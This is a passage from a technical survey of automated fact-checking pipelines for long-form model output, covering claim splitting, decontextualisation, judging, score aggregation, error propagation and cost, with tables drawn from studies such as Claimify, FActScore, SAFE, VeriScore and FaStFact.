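To measure what the claims captured, GPT-4o divided each sentence into elements, such as the number of stars, and labelled each element checkable or not. To test whether a claim had enough context, it wrote a second version with as much context as possible. A search engine retrieved evidence for each version separately, and the model checked each version against the evidence retrieved for it. A claim failed if the two verdicts differed. It also failed if the evidence retrieved for it supported the claim but not the longer version, which catches accidental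 matches. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" came from a sentence about Stephen Miller's role in immigration policy, but it could otherwise pass because of a page about a building architect called John Miller.

| Method | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable elements captured | Uncheckable elements left out | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
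| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Almost everything VeriScore extracted followed from the source, but it missed 44% of the checkable elements and returned nothing for about a third of the sentences that people had marked as factual. SAFE, a search-based fact-checker, and DnD, a splitting prompt, have no instructions for sentences without facts. They extracted most of the checkable material, but also most of the opinions and filler. Which fault is worse depends on the purpose. An editor looking for errors needs the missing 44%, while uncheckable claims can lower a precision score because no source will support them.

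Metropolitansky and Larson designed both the criteria and the winning method, and they chose not to score atomicity, on which a finer splitter might have done better. GPT-4o both extracted the claims and graded them. Reassuringly, when the researchers checked its grading by hand, they agreed with it on 75 of 80 judgments of whether a claim followed from its source, and on 97% of the labels for captured elements in another sample.

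Removing the selection step from Claimify lowered its overall score for capturing the right elements from 83.7 to 54.4. Removing disambiguation lowered it to 75.9, still well above the other methods. Most of Claimify's advantage therefore came from selecting what to check. Neither removal significantly affected whether claims had enough context.

### How much the score depends on the splitter

Wanner and colleagues measured how the choice of splitter affects FActScore. They ran seven splitters on the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models, and checked all the claims with the same judge. The table gives the results for GPT-4's biographies.

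| Splitter | Claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's examples, with an instruction to split as much as possible | 58.2 | 56.1% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 57.9 | 55.9% |
| FActScore's prompt with fewer examples | 59.2 | 54.9% |
| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims | 36.2 | 54.8% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis of the sentence | 48.6 | 53.3% |
| Prompt with examples that Wanner and colleagues split by hand | 77.7 | 51.1% |
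| Grammatical parser | 63.6 | 35.6% |

The scores range from about 36% to 56%, mostly because the parser scores well below the other splitters. It extracts fragments using grammatical rules, and a model then turns them into sentences. The results include "Rights are civil", from a mention of civil rights, and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", from a sentence about John Nash's education. The original sentences did not support 17% of the claims the parser extracted from biographies written by GPT-4. When Wanner and colleagues removed unsupported claims from every splitter's output, the parser's score rose to 43.8%, but the other scores rose by a similar amount. They suspect that many of the parser's remaining claims are too odd to confirm with Wikipedia.

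Scores from the six prompted splitters differ by only five points, but mixing splitters can still reverse a comparison between two models. With any one of them, GPT-4 scores about three or four points higher than ChatGPT. But if an evaluator split GPT-4's biographies with the hand-made examples and ChatGPT's with FActScore's prompt, ChatGPT would score higher, 52.2% to 51.1%. Among the 12 models, GPT-4 ranked first and ChatGPT second with all six prompted splitters, whereas GPT-4 ranked third with the parser. Rankings are therefore fairly reliable if the evaluator uses the same prompted splitter for every model.

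The examples in the prompt mattered more than the instruction. The top two prompts in the table have the same examples but differently worded instructions, and they gave nearly identical results. The hand-made examples, which Wanner and colleagues based on Bertrand Russell's idea that complex statements consist of simple ones, produced a third more claims than FActScore's examples did. Wanner and colleagues prefer the splitter that uses the hand-made examples because it yields the most claims that the original sentence supports. A splitter can score well on that measure by being thorough, but also by splitting a fact into trivial pieces.

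#### How often splitters make mistakes

Human splits are not a fixed standard either. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Factcheck-Bench* that "atomic" is subjective. For example, one could check "Canada is a constitutional monarchy, and as such, it does not have a king" as one claim or two. Their annotators and ChatGPT both split 277 factual sentences from ChatGPT's answers and got different numbers of claims for 66 of them (24%). ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 of these and fewer for 18. For the other 211 sentences, the number of claims matched and the wording was very similar. However, the annotators were editing automatic splits, which probably increased the agreement.

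Outright mistakes seem to be uncommon with recent models. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, check answers to veterinary questions against the excerpts that the answers cite. They inspected 120 segments, most of them about a sentence long, after a model had split them into claims. Eleven segments, or 9%, had problems:

- In five, the meaning had shifted slightly.
- Three still contained a claim that needed splitting.
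- Two had a word such as "it" that no longer referred to anything.
- One produced an uninformative claim.

The researchers found no invented claims and no omissions. They then corrected the 11 splits by hand and scored them again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the corrections changed the scores of those segments by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments.

### Adding context without adding claims

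Splitting removes context that the judge may need, so most methods rewrite each unit to be understandable on its own, which is called decontextualisation. Replacing "she" with a name is the easy part, but a name does not always give the judge enough context.

Suppose a model writing about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson wrongly credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) uses her as an example to show how much context a claim needs.

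| Subject of the claim "… won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Ann Jansson | The judge finds a page about another Ann Jansson, who did win such a medal, and accepts the false claim. |
| Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer | The page has to be about the footballer, so the judge can reject the claim. |
| Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF | The page also has to confirm her birthday and her club, so the judge might reject even a true claim about her. |

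The longest version is no longer atomic because it contains the medal, a date of birth and a club, so a verdict of "not supported" could refer to any of them.

Gunjal and Durrett call the middle version a molecular fact and define it by two conditions. If c is a claim from a response r to a prompt x, the rewritten claim m must mean by itself what c meant in the context of x and r. Among all the rewrites that achieve this, the best one is

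m* = argmax |E(m)|,

where E(m) is the set of documents that fully support m. In other words, the rewrite should use the identifying detail that sources are most likely to mention. For a rugby player called Jason Martin, "rugby player" is better than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys". Nobody can count all the supporting documents, so the formula serves as a guide for writing prompts.

Gunjal and Durrett's method first has GPT-4 Turbo name the main subject of the claim and decide whether it knows of several people or things with that name. If it does, it picks a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession or year of birth. It then finds that detail in the original response and adds it to the claim. Gunjal and Durrett report that this balances brevity with accuracy when names are ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the method relies on the model's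 memory to detect ambiguity, and that it forces the model to choose a meaning even when the text does not determine one.

#### How often added context does harm

Gunjal and Durrett also measured how often ordinary rewriting adds too much to a claim. They started with 812 claims from Factcheck-Bench's ChatGPT answers and looked for rewritten claims that contained more than one atomic fact. In one case, "The album was released in 2018" had become a claim about the release of the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area". A model then wrote an article that supported every fact in the answer except one of the added details, such as that the album was a compilation. If the article supported the original claim but not the rewritten one, the added detail had made a true fact look unsupported.

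This happened to 13.4% of all claims with a simple rewriting prompt and to 3.9% with SAFE's more restrictive one. The researchers read these cases and judged the added detail unnecessary in 72.5% of those from the simple prompt and 43.8% of those from SAFE's, or about 10% and 2% of all claims. At the average rate of 6%, an answer with 15 claims would have roughly a 60% chance of at least one such problem if they occurred independently.

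#### Showing the judge two versions

An evaluator can also keep the context separate from the claim. In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) give the judge a bare claim and a rewritten version of it. They ask the judge to check only the bare claim and to use the rewritten version to understand it. Their DnD prompt produces both versions in one call. They compared this with several other arrangements on the 12 models' biographies. The table shows the average scores from arrangements that split and rewrite in separate calls.

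| What the judge checks | Context it receives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claims | None | 33.0% |
| Claims split first, then rewritten | None | 46.0% |
| Claims split from rewritten sentences | None | 44.6% |
| Bare claims | The original sentence | 41.5% |
| Bare claims | The rewritten claim | 46.4% |
| Claims split from rewritten sentences | The rewritten sentence | 61.5% |

The score nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom row, although the biographies, source and judge stay the same. It varies far less between different splitting prompts. Even for the bare claims, the judge's prompt named the biography's topic, so the judge had some help interpreting words like "she".

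With the DnD prompt, replacing bare claims with rewritten ones changed 19% of verdicts, mostly from false to true. About half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun. Showing the judge both versions of each claim changed 17% of verdicts, almost always to true. Wanner and colleagues give examples of the changes but do not compare the verdicts with human labels, so the higher scores do not show that the judgments improved.

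Two examples from Wanner and colleagues show that adding context to a claim can introduce errors. In one, a rewriting step described the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera by the real name of a different wrestler. The judge rejected the rewritten claim that he began his wrestling career, but accepted the bare claim when it saw both versions. In the other, the judge wrongly rejected the bare claim that Prince Daniel belongs to the Swedish royal family, but accepted a version that also described him as a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. They present this as a success for context, but Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, so the judge had accepted a claim with a false detail.

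Rewriting sentences before splitting them into claims can add the same background to several sentences. A biography of Quentin Tarantino may then yield several copies of the claim that he is an American filmmaker, and each copy counts towards the score. When claims were split from rewritten sentences, removing duplicates lowered the score from 44.6% to 40.9%.

Some context is difficult to restore by any method. Wang and colleagues cite a text about Canada that calls Queen Elizabeth II queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms. To make "other" clear, the rewriter has to add Canada back, either by writing "15 realms other than Canada" or by changing the number to 16. Claimify can similarly overlook a missing date. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, but nobody can check it without knowing the period.

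### Fitting the units to the judge

The best size for a unit may also depend on the model that judges it. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, tested this by merging FActScore's human-checked facts into larger claims and splitting them into smaller ones. They measure size as

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim),

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0, and a claim with four has atomicity 2. At −1, claims are partly trivial, such as "String exists" from a fact about a poetry collection called *The String*.

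Each judge's confidence was measured as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama-3-8B was most confident about claims with one fact, an older Llama model about claims with two, and a small model trained on FActScore data about claims with four. Confidence correlated strongly with accuracy across the experiments, at 0.88. This correlation makes confidence an attractive training target, since measuring it requires no human labels.

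Dynamic decomposition trains a small network to decide whether to split each claim in two or leave it whole. The network receives a reward when the resulting claims make the judge more confident. On claims of two or four facts, confidence rose by 0.07 on average compared with four fixed splitters. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on claims from PerplexityAI, but many of the accuracies it was compared with were below 40%, which is worse than guessing.

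On ChatGPT's claims, accuracy mostly fell. For claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, it was 65%, compared with 81% to 89% for the fixed splitters. Averaged over both claim sizes and all three ways of prompting the judge, it was 63% against 74%. Lu and colleagues call this change a negligible gain, but their own figures show a loss. They acknowledge that training can raise a judge's confidence without making it more accurate, which they attribute to the judge's limits.

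Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, address this weakness by training on labelled texts. They train Llama-3.1-8B to reason through four steps in one call: find the checkable part, add context, identify relations such as cause or attribution, and write the claims. They first train it on 13,700 splits by a much larger Llama model. They then train it with rewards for correct formatting, for claim quality as judged by another model using a checklist, and for splits that help the judge reach the correct verdict.

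The splitter's reward for helping the judge is 1 − (p − ℓ)². ℓ is 1 if the text is supported and 0 if not, and p is the geometric mean of the probabilities the judge gives to the claims. If the judge gives two claims probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, p is 0.6. The reward is then 0.84 if the text is supported and 0.64 if it isn't. This reward falls when the judge is confidently wrong, whereas a reward for confidence alone would not.

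The table shows averages over six test settings. Macro F1 gives equal weight to how well the system identifies supported and unsupported texts.

| Splitter | Claims per text | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt, Llama 8B | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| Dynamic decomposition, Llama 70B | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| New prompt without training, Llama 8B | 7.8 | 69.2 |
| VeriScore prompt, Llama 8B | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| New prompt without training, Llama 405B | 8.7 | 71.1 |
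| Trained splitter, Llama 8B | 8.1 | 71.8 |

The trained splitter slightly outperformed a prompted model about 50 times its size. It also produced about a third as many claims as the FActScore prompt, which reduces the number of searches and judging calls. Three of the researchers rated splits without knowing which method had produced them, and found that FActScore's claims covered the text well but overlapped heavily and included trivial ones, such as that a date is a date.

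The low score for dynamic decomposition is harder to interpret because Magomere and colleagues ran it with its original judge instead of the one they used for the other methods. Still, the method produced fewer than two claims per text, which makes it hard to isolate an error. It identified only 8% of the unsupported long Copilot answers, while the trained splitter identified 50%.

Better splitting did not solve the hardest cases, which were the two settings out of six that required a verdict on a whole response. On the Copilot answers, balanced accuracy was between 50% and 56% for every splitter, where guessing would give 50%. On the other set, ChatGPT answers to questions about world knowledge, it was between 53% and 60%, and the trained splitter did worse than the VeriScore prompt.

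The experiments also suggest that evaluators should not tune a splitter only to one judge. When the researchers trained the 8B model without the larger model's examples and the checklist, it produced fewer and coarser claims. Its macro F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on PerplexityAI sentences, which resembled the training data, but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on the world-knowledge questions. The fully trained splitter scored 73.2 and 67.2 on the same two sets. With a judge not used in its training, it still scored higher than the untrained version in five of the six settings, though by less than a point in two.

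## Judging each unit and combining the verdicts

After splitting a text into claims, the evaluator has to decide how many claims to give the judge in each call, what evidence to include and how to combine the verdicts. The same verdicts can produce a pass or a fail, depending on how the evaluator combines them.

### One call or many

The VeriScore pipeline judges each claim in a separate call, with the search results for that claim. Kartáč and colleagues put all the claims from one segment of a veterinary answer into a single call, with the excerpts that the segment cites. The judge returns a list that repeats each claim and gives a short explanation and a verdict for it. *VeriFastScore* gives a trained model the whole response and all the evidence in one call, and the model writes out the claims and their verdicts together.

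The verdicts in a joint call are not isolated from one another, because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything already in its context. With separate calls, the verdict vᵢ on claim cᵢ comes from

P(vᵢ | cᵢ, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the evidence for that claim. In a joint call it comes from

P(vᵢ | y, e, c₁, v₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, vᵢ₋₁, cᵢ),

where y is the whole response and e is all the evidence. If the judge has just accepted nine claims about Varga, those nine verdicts are part of its input for the tenth, and so is the biography's confident prose. An instruction to treat each claim independently removes none of this from the context. A joint call also has the evidence in view while it decides what to list, so it could pass over a claim that the evidence doesn't mention. A splitter that works before the search cannot make that mistake.

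These influences do not always reduce accuracy. Xie and Alanwar found that grouping items changed many verdicts but left overall accuracy almost the same. Kartáč and colleagues tested a different kind of grouping, using one call both to check the claims and to rate how harmful each would be if wrong. The correlation between the judge's support verdicts and those of veterinary experts fell from 0.790 to 0.768 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and from 0.730 to 0.720 for the open model Gemma 4 31B. Kartáč and colleagues did not compare one call per claim with one call per segment.

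### What evidence the judge sees

If the evaluator has a trusted reference, every judge call can use it. Otherwise the pipeline has to find evidence, and a poor search can make a true claim look false. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejects the claim because it checks only Flaherty's Wikipedia page, which doesn't list the film's director, although the film's page confirms it.

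Web search draws on more material, but many pipelines show the judge only the snippet under each search result. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *FaStfact* that these snippets averaged 24 words. They instead fetched the full pages, which averaged about 7,050 words, and gave the judge the passages most relevant to the claim.

When a claim is unsupported, the evidence has often neither confirmed nor contradicted it. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, and found that 55% were supported, 42% were inconclusive and fewer than 3% were contradicted. Most pipelines, including VeriScore, count both inconclusive and contradicted claims as unsupported, so a precision of 55% does not mean that 45% of the claims are false.

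### A general model or a small verifier

Comparing a short claim with a passage is a task narrow enough for a small model to learn. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a verifier with 770 million parameters, trained on about 21,000 examples from an existing dataset and another 14,000 that the researchers made with GPT-4. In one of their two methods for making examples, GPT-4 wrote, for each fact in a claim, two sentences that supported the fact only when combined. It then wrote one document that contained both sentences and another that left one out. The small model had to check every part of the claim to tell the documents apart.

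On about 13,000 examples with human labels, the small model reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims. The whole test cost $0.24 in computing time with the small model and $107 with GPT-4, at the prices of the time. The difference adds up because a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, and comparing each with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks.

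The small verifier returns a score without an explanation, so an editor can't see why a claim failed. Small general models can provide explanations, but the quality of their judgments varies. In Kartáč and colleagues' tests, Gemma 4 31B correlated with the experts at 0.72 on whether the excerpts supported a claim, close to the best judge's 0.78. Two other open models of about the same size reached only 0.40 and 0.45, and the weakest judges accepted too many claims.

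### SAFE from start to finish

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, was an influential early attempt to check claims on any subject against the open web. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2024. It splits a response with a version of FActScore's prompt, then takes every claim through four steps:

1. **Make the claim self-contained.** A model replaces vague references, so that "She moved to Canada" becomes "Ilona Varga moved to Canada".
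2. **Test relevance.** The model decides whether the claim bears on the question and drops it if not.
3. **Search.** The model writes a Google query and collects the results, five times by default.
4. **Decide.** The model reasons about the results and labels the claim supported or not supported.

According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. It also cost about a twentieth as much as the human annotators. Wei and colleagues called this superhuman performance. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not a professional fact-checker.

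If the sample was typical, these figures imply that SAFE was right on at most 93% of facts. That total combines the 72% on which it agreed with the annotators and the 21% on which it disagreed and was right (76% of the remaining 28%). SAFE's accuracy would be lower if both were wrong on any of the facts where they agreed. The comparison was also uneven, because the labels came from FActScore's biographies, whose annotators had worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. Zhao and colleagues later gave three annotators full internet access and had them check 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority of these annotators on 84.5% of the facts, and FActScore on 70.0%.

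The relevance test was harmful. Wei and colleagues had justified it with the example of a model that mentions the Nile is in Egypt when asked about the Eiffel Tower. Song and colleagues never saw such an answer. When they ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts, the relevance test removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of these gave the construction dates of a Sicilian castle, in an answer to a question that asked for examples of beautiful castles. Most of the other removed claims were empty statements, such as the claim that the castle is itself, which a better splitter would not have produced.

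SAFE was also slow. Zhao and colleagues measured 28.7 minutes and $0.49 per response when it handled the claims one after another. Later pipelines removed or merged most of its steps. VeriScore's splitter adds context and skips uncheckable material as it extracts the claims, so it doesn't need the first two steps. Zhao and colleagues' method, BAFE, first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. It rewrites the claim and runs a single web search only if the page doesn't support the claim. BAFE agreed with the annotators on 89.3% of the facts, and each response took 7.2 minutes and cost $0.07. Zhao and colleagues suspect that SAFE's extra queries mostly returned duplicates and noise.

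Researchers now use SAFE mainly for comparison, though its scoring rule has lasted better than its procedure. *ElementCheck* (2026), for example, includes SAFE as a baseline alongside VeriScore and FaStFact (Wan and colleagues' pipeline).

### From verdicts to a score

Let S be the number of supported claims in a response and N the number of unsupported ones. In these terms, precision is

P = S / (S + N),

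which a model can raise by saying very little. SAFE's rule counters this with a target, K, for the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain:

R = min(S/K, 1),

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

If S is zero, the score is zero. The Varga biography has eight supported claims and two unsupported ones, so its precision is 0.80 for any K, but its F1@K depends heavily on K.

| K | R | F1@K |
|---|---|---|
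| 8 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

There is no agreed way to choose K. *FactAlign* (2024) reports F1@100 for prompts that ask for as many details as possible. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims across all the responses in a domain, so adding a few models that make many claims can raise K and lower the other models' scores. Wan and colleagues object that the target is circular because it depends on the splitter and on the models under test. They add that R stops at 1, so further trivial claims carry no penalty.

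R is usually called recall, but it doesn't measure coverage of a reference, so any eight true statements about Varga would earn the same R. Definitions also differ between papers that use the same name. *VeriFastScore* divides the total number of claims, including unsupported ones, by K. At K = 10, a response with two true claims and eight false ones then scores 0.33, whereas SAFE's formula gives 0.20.

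Wan and colleagues replace K with K′, the number of claims that human annotators find in the particular response, and penalise deviations in both directions:

R = 2 / (1 + exp(γ|S − K′|)),

where γ sets how steep the penalty is. This is useful for testing whether a pipeline extracts the right number of claims. It is less useful for comparing models, because the target now shrinks with the response. An answer that consists of one true claim has S = K′ = 1 and gets a perfect score.

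#### Strict rules

Sometimes one bad unit makes the whole text unacceptable. The all-must-pass rule takes the minimum of the verdicts, so a text passes only if every claim does. The maximum rule, used when higher scores are worse, gives the text the score of its worst unit. For example, a team that cuts a long transcript into chunks might flag the whole transcript if any chunk looks harmful.

Taking the maximum can also favour the text. *MiniCheck* treats a sentence as supported if at least one of several documents supports it. In its experiments that split sentences into facts, a sentence passed only if all of its facts passed.

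#### Weights

Precision treats a wrong drug dose and a wrong publication year alike. Kartáč and colleagues therefore have a judge rate each claim from 1, for no clinical consequence, to 5, for direct harm to a patient. The rating assumes that the claim is wrong and that a vet acts on it. If wᵢ is the rating and vᵢ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise,

score = 1 − Σ wᵢᵖ(1 − vᵢ) / Σ wᵢᵖ, with p = 2.426.

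The value of p was chosen so that claims rated 5 carry half of the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. An answer might have one claim about a dose, rated 5, and four about when studies appeared, each rated 1. The dose claim then has a weight of 49.6, and the others have a weight of 1 each. If only the dose is unsupported, the score is 7%. If only one date is unsupported, the score is 98%. Precision would be 80% in both cases.

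In practice the weights helped less than this example suggests. Kartáč and colleagues computed the same weighted score from expert labels, then tested how well a judge's scores correlated with it. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the correlation across whole answers was 0.772 with weights and 0.788 without. The weights did help with the plain sum Σ wᵢᵖ(1 − vᵢ), which measures the total unverified risk in a segment, where the correlation was 0.740 with weights and 0.666 without. Harm is also harder to label than support. The experts' agreement was 0.46 on harm and 0.62 on support, where 1 is perfect agreement.

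### How judging errors add up

Suppose that 80% of the claims in a set of texts are true, and that the judge accepts 95% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Out of 100 claims, the average result is:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| False claims | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The reported precision is exactly right even though eight verdicts are wrong, because the judge rejected four true claims and accepted four false ones. An editor who checks only the 20 rejected claims will find the first four errors but miss the other four.

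The formula that Lee and colleagues use for whole responses applies to claims too. If the judge accepts a share a of true claims and a share b of false ones, and θ is the true precision, the reported precision m is on average

m = aθ + b(1 − θ) = b + (a − b)θ.

Subtracting b and dividing by a − b gives the correction:

θ = (m − b) / (a − b).

If this judge reports 65% for one system and 87.5% for another, the corrected figures are 0.45 / 0.75 = 60% and 0.675 / 0.75 = 90%. The judge still ranks the two systems correctly, but the reported gap is 22.5 points when the real one is 30.

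The human-labelled claims used to estimate a and b should resemble those in the test. The correction also magnifies random error by a factor of 1/(a − b). This factor is 1.33 for this judge, but 3.3 for one that accepts 65% of false claims.

Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Over 400 answers, their pipeline's average score differed from the score based on human labels by only 0.012, but the gaps were larger within the five sources of questions.

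| Source of questions | Score from human labels | Pipeline's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 0.522 | 0.677 | +0.155 |
| General questions (Factcheck-Bench) | 0.802 | 0.776 | −0.026 |
| Concepts and objects (LongFact) | 0.833 | 0.808 | −0.025 |
| Open questions and essays (HelloBench) | 0.889 | 0.774 | −0.115 |
| Expert questions (ExpertQA) | 0.901 | 0.858 | −0.043 |
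| All | 0.792 | 0.780 | −0.012 |

The pipeline scored the least accurate answers too high and all the others too low, as the formula predicts for a judge with fixed error rates. The match is only approximate because F1@K′ scores also depend on the number of claims. A developer who used the pipeline only for biographies would get a far less accurate score than the overall figure implies.

#### Strict rules multiply errors

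Under all-must-pass, mistakes on true claims cannot cancel mistakes on false ones. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a perfect text with 30 claims fails with probability

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

A text with one false claim among the 30 fails about 95% of the time, but a failure is only weak evidence that the text contains an error. To fail fewer than 10% of error-free texts, the judge could wrongly reject at most 0.35% of true claims.

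The maximum rule has the same problem. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks, it flags a harmless transcript of 40 chunks with probability 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%. When a claim needs support from only one document, the accumulated errors instead make the judge accept too many false claims. A judge that wrongly finds support for a false claim in 2% of documents will accept about 10% of false claims if it checks each claim against five documents.

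An evaluator can loosen the rule so that a text fails only when the judge rejects at least four of its 30 claims. Then 94% of perfect texts pass, but so do most texts with one or two false claims. The evaluator can instead recheck every rejected claim and reject it only if it fails again. Only 7% of perfect texts then fail, but the share of false claims that the judge accepts rises from 20% to 36%.

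#### When errors come together

These probabilities all assume that the judge's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one claim does not make a mistake on another more likely. This assumption is often unrealistic because claims from the same text may depend on the same bad search result, or on a rewriting step that confused two people with the same name.

Suppose the search fails for one text in ten, the judge then rejects half of that text's true claims, and it makes no false alarms on other texts. The false-alarm rate is still 5% per claim, but only about 10% of perfect texts fail instead of 79%. A second check would hardly help if it used the same search results. The safest way to measure how often perfect texts fail is therefore to count failures among texts that people have checked in full, not to calculate the rate from errors on single claims.

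Correlated errors don't change the average precision over many texts, but they make the score of each text less reliable. If every pair of errors in a text has correlation ρ, then n verdicts are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 30 verdicts are worth only about eight.

Zhao and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims in GPT-4o's biographies, and almost none between errors in claims further apart. A judge's mistakes may cluster more or less than these errors do. *FactReasoner* (2025) builds a graph of the logical relations among the claims and the retrieved passages, then computes how probable each claim is given the whole graph. It significantly outperformed methods that prompt a model for each verdict.

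### What it costs, and how to make it cheaper

An average response in *VeriFastScore* has 14 sentences and 23 verifiable claims. To score it, VeriScore needs 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 calls to judge the claims. These 60 operations take about 100 seconds, which is tolerable for a single report but too slow for training a model on millions of responses.

The faster method searches the web once per sentence and pools the results into about 4,000 tokens of evidence. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on VeriScore's output, then produces all the claims and verdicts in a single call. The average time fell from 104 seconds to 23. The paper reports a 6.6-fold speedup, but these averages imply 4.5. The table shows how closely the results matched VeriScore's.

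| Model and evidence | Same verdict | Different verdict | Claim missing | Correlation of response scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama, one search per claim | 71.6% | 15.5% | 12.3% | 0.87 |
| Trained Llama, one search per sentence | 66% | 17.6% | 15% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o with examples, one search per sentence | 19.3% | 8.2% | 71.2% | 0.33 |

Most of the disagreement remains in the first row, where the model used the evidence VeriScore had retrieved. The cheaper search therefore explains only a small part of it, although the rows cover somewhat different sets of responses. GPT-4o, a 2024 model without special training for the task, found no claims in 29% of responses.

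When the joint model and VeriScore differ, VeriScore is sometimes the one that is wrong. One response said that a rainforest's unpredictable weather can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, while the joint model extracted the claim correctly. A manual review of 401 claims from 21 responses found that the joint model had invented none but had missed claims in 29% of the responses. The method is more dependable for ranking models than for finding errors. Across 12 models, its average scores had a 0.94 correlation with VeriScore's.

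FaStFact saves calls in two other ways. It extracts claims from large chunks instead of single sentences, and it skips the search for claims that the extracting model labels with high confidence. The model labels each claim from memory during extraction, with options such as "supported", "likely supported" and "unsure". The pipeline accepts a label only if it is definite and the model gave it a probability above a set threshold. All other claims go to a web search and a separate judging call.

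Sentence-by-sentence checking takes N + M model calls for N sentences and M claims. FaStFact takes N/w + pM calls, where w is the number of sentences per chunk and p is the share of claims that still need checking. For a response with 30 sentences and 18 claims, FaStFact could take 10 calls instead of 48 if one chunk holds the whole response and half the claims still need checking. Wan and colleagues compared their pipeline with four others, using the same underlying model in each.

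| Pipeline | Tokens per response | Average score (from human labels: 0.792) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 49,622 | 0.960 |
| VeriScore | 22,848 | 0.899 |
| FActScore's method with Google Search | 7,893 | 0.919 |
| FaStFact | 5,615 | 0.780 |
| FacTool | 4,480 | 0.987 |

The four older pipelines all scored the answers too high, and the most expensive was among the worst. The comparison probably favours FaStFact. The annotators appear to have started from its claim lists, since Wan and colleagues report how many claims people removed, added and revised. The overall scores also match closely despite large errors within individual sources. If a judge labelling claims from memory shares a misconception with the model that wrote the answer, it may confidently accept the error and never search.

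Larger chunks don't seem to reduce quality. The number of claims that FaStFact extracted came closest to the human count when it read at least 28 sentences at a time. Splitting single sentences into facts is harder to justify, because it raised the cost of running GPT-4 on *MiniCheck*'s benchmark from $107 to $212. The extra expense is worthwhile only if the verdicts improve.

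## Does splitting make judgments of factual support more accurate?

A fair test has one judge check the same texts against the same evidence twice, once whole and once split into parts, and compares both sets of verdicts with trusted labels. Several studies come close to this design, but their results disagree. The results seem to conflict less after accounting for what each study split, how it defined a correct label, and how it combined the verdicts.

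### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Zhang compared four prompts. In each, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labels the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct candidate that leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported. The first prompt instructs the judge to split the candidate into claims and check each one against the reference. The second provides a rubric covering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and instructs the judge not to split anything. The third instructs the judge to split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each one. The fourth combines the first and third. Each prompt takes a single call, and the instructions are about equally detailed.

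The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets. TruthfulQA has questions that people often answer with a misconception, ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with long lists of correct answers. Zhang paired each question with two candidate answers, for a total of 400 candidates per dataset. One candidate copies the reference word for word. The other is a misconception for TruthfulQA, and about half of the required answers for ASQA and QAMPARI. The table shows the percentage of candidates that each judge labelled correctly.

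| Dataset | Judge | Split the candidate | Whole-response rubric | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
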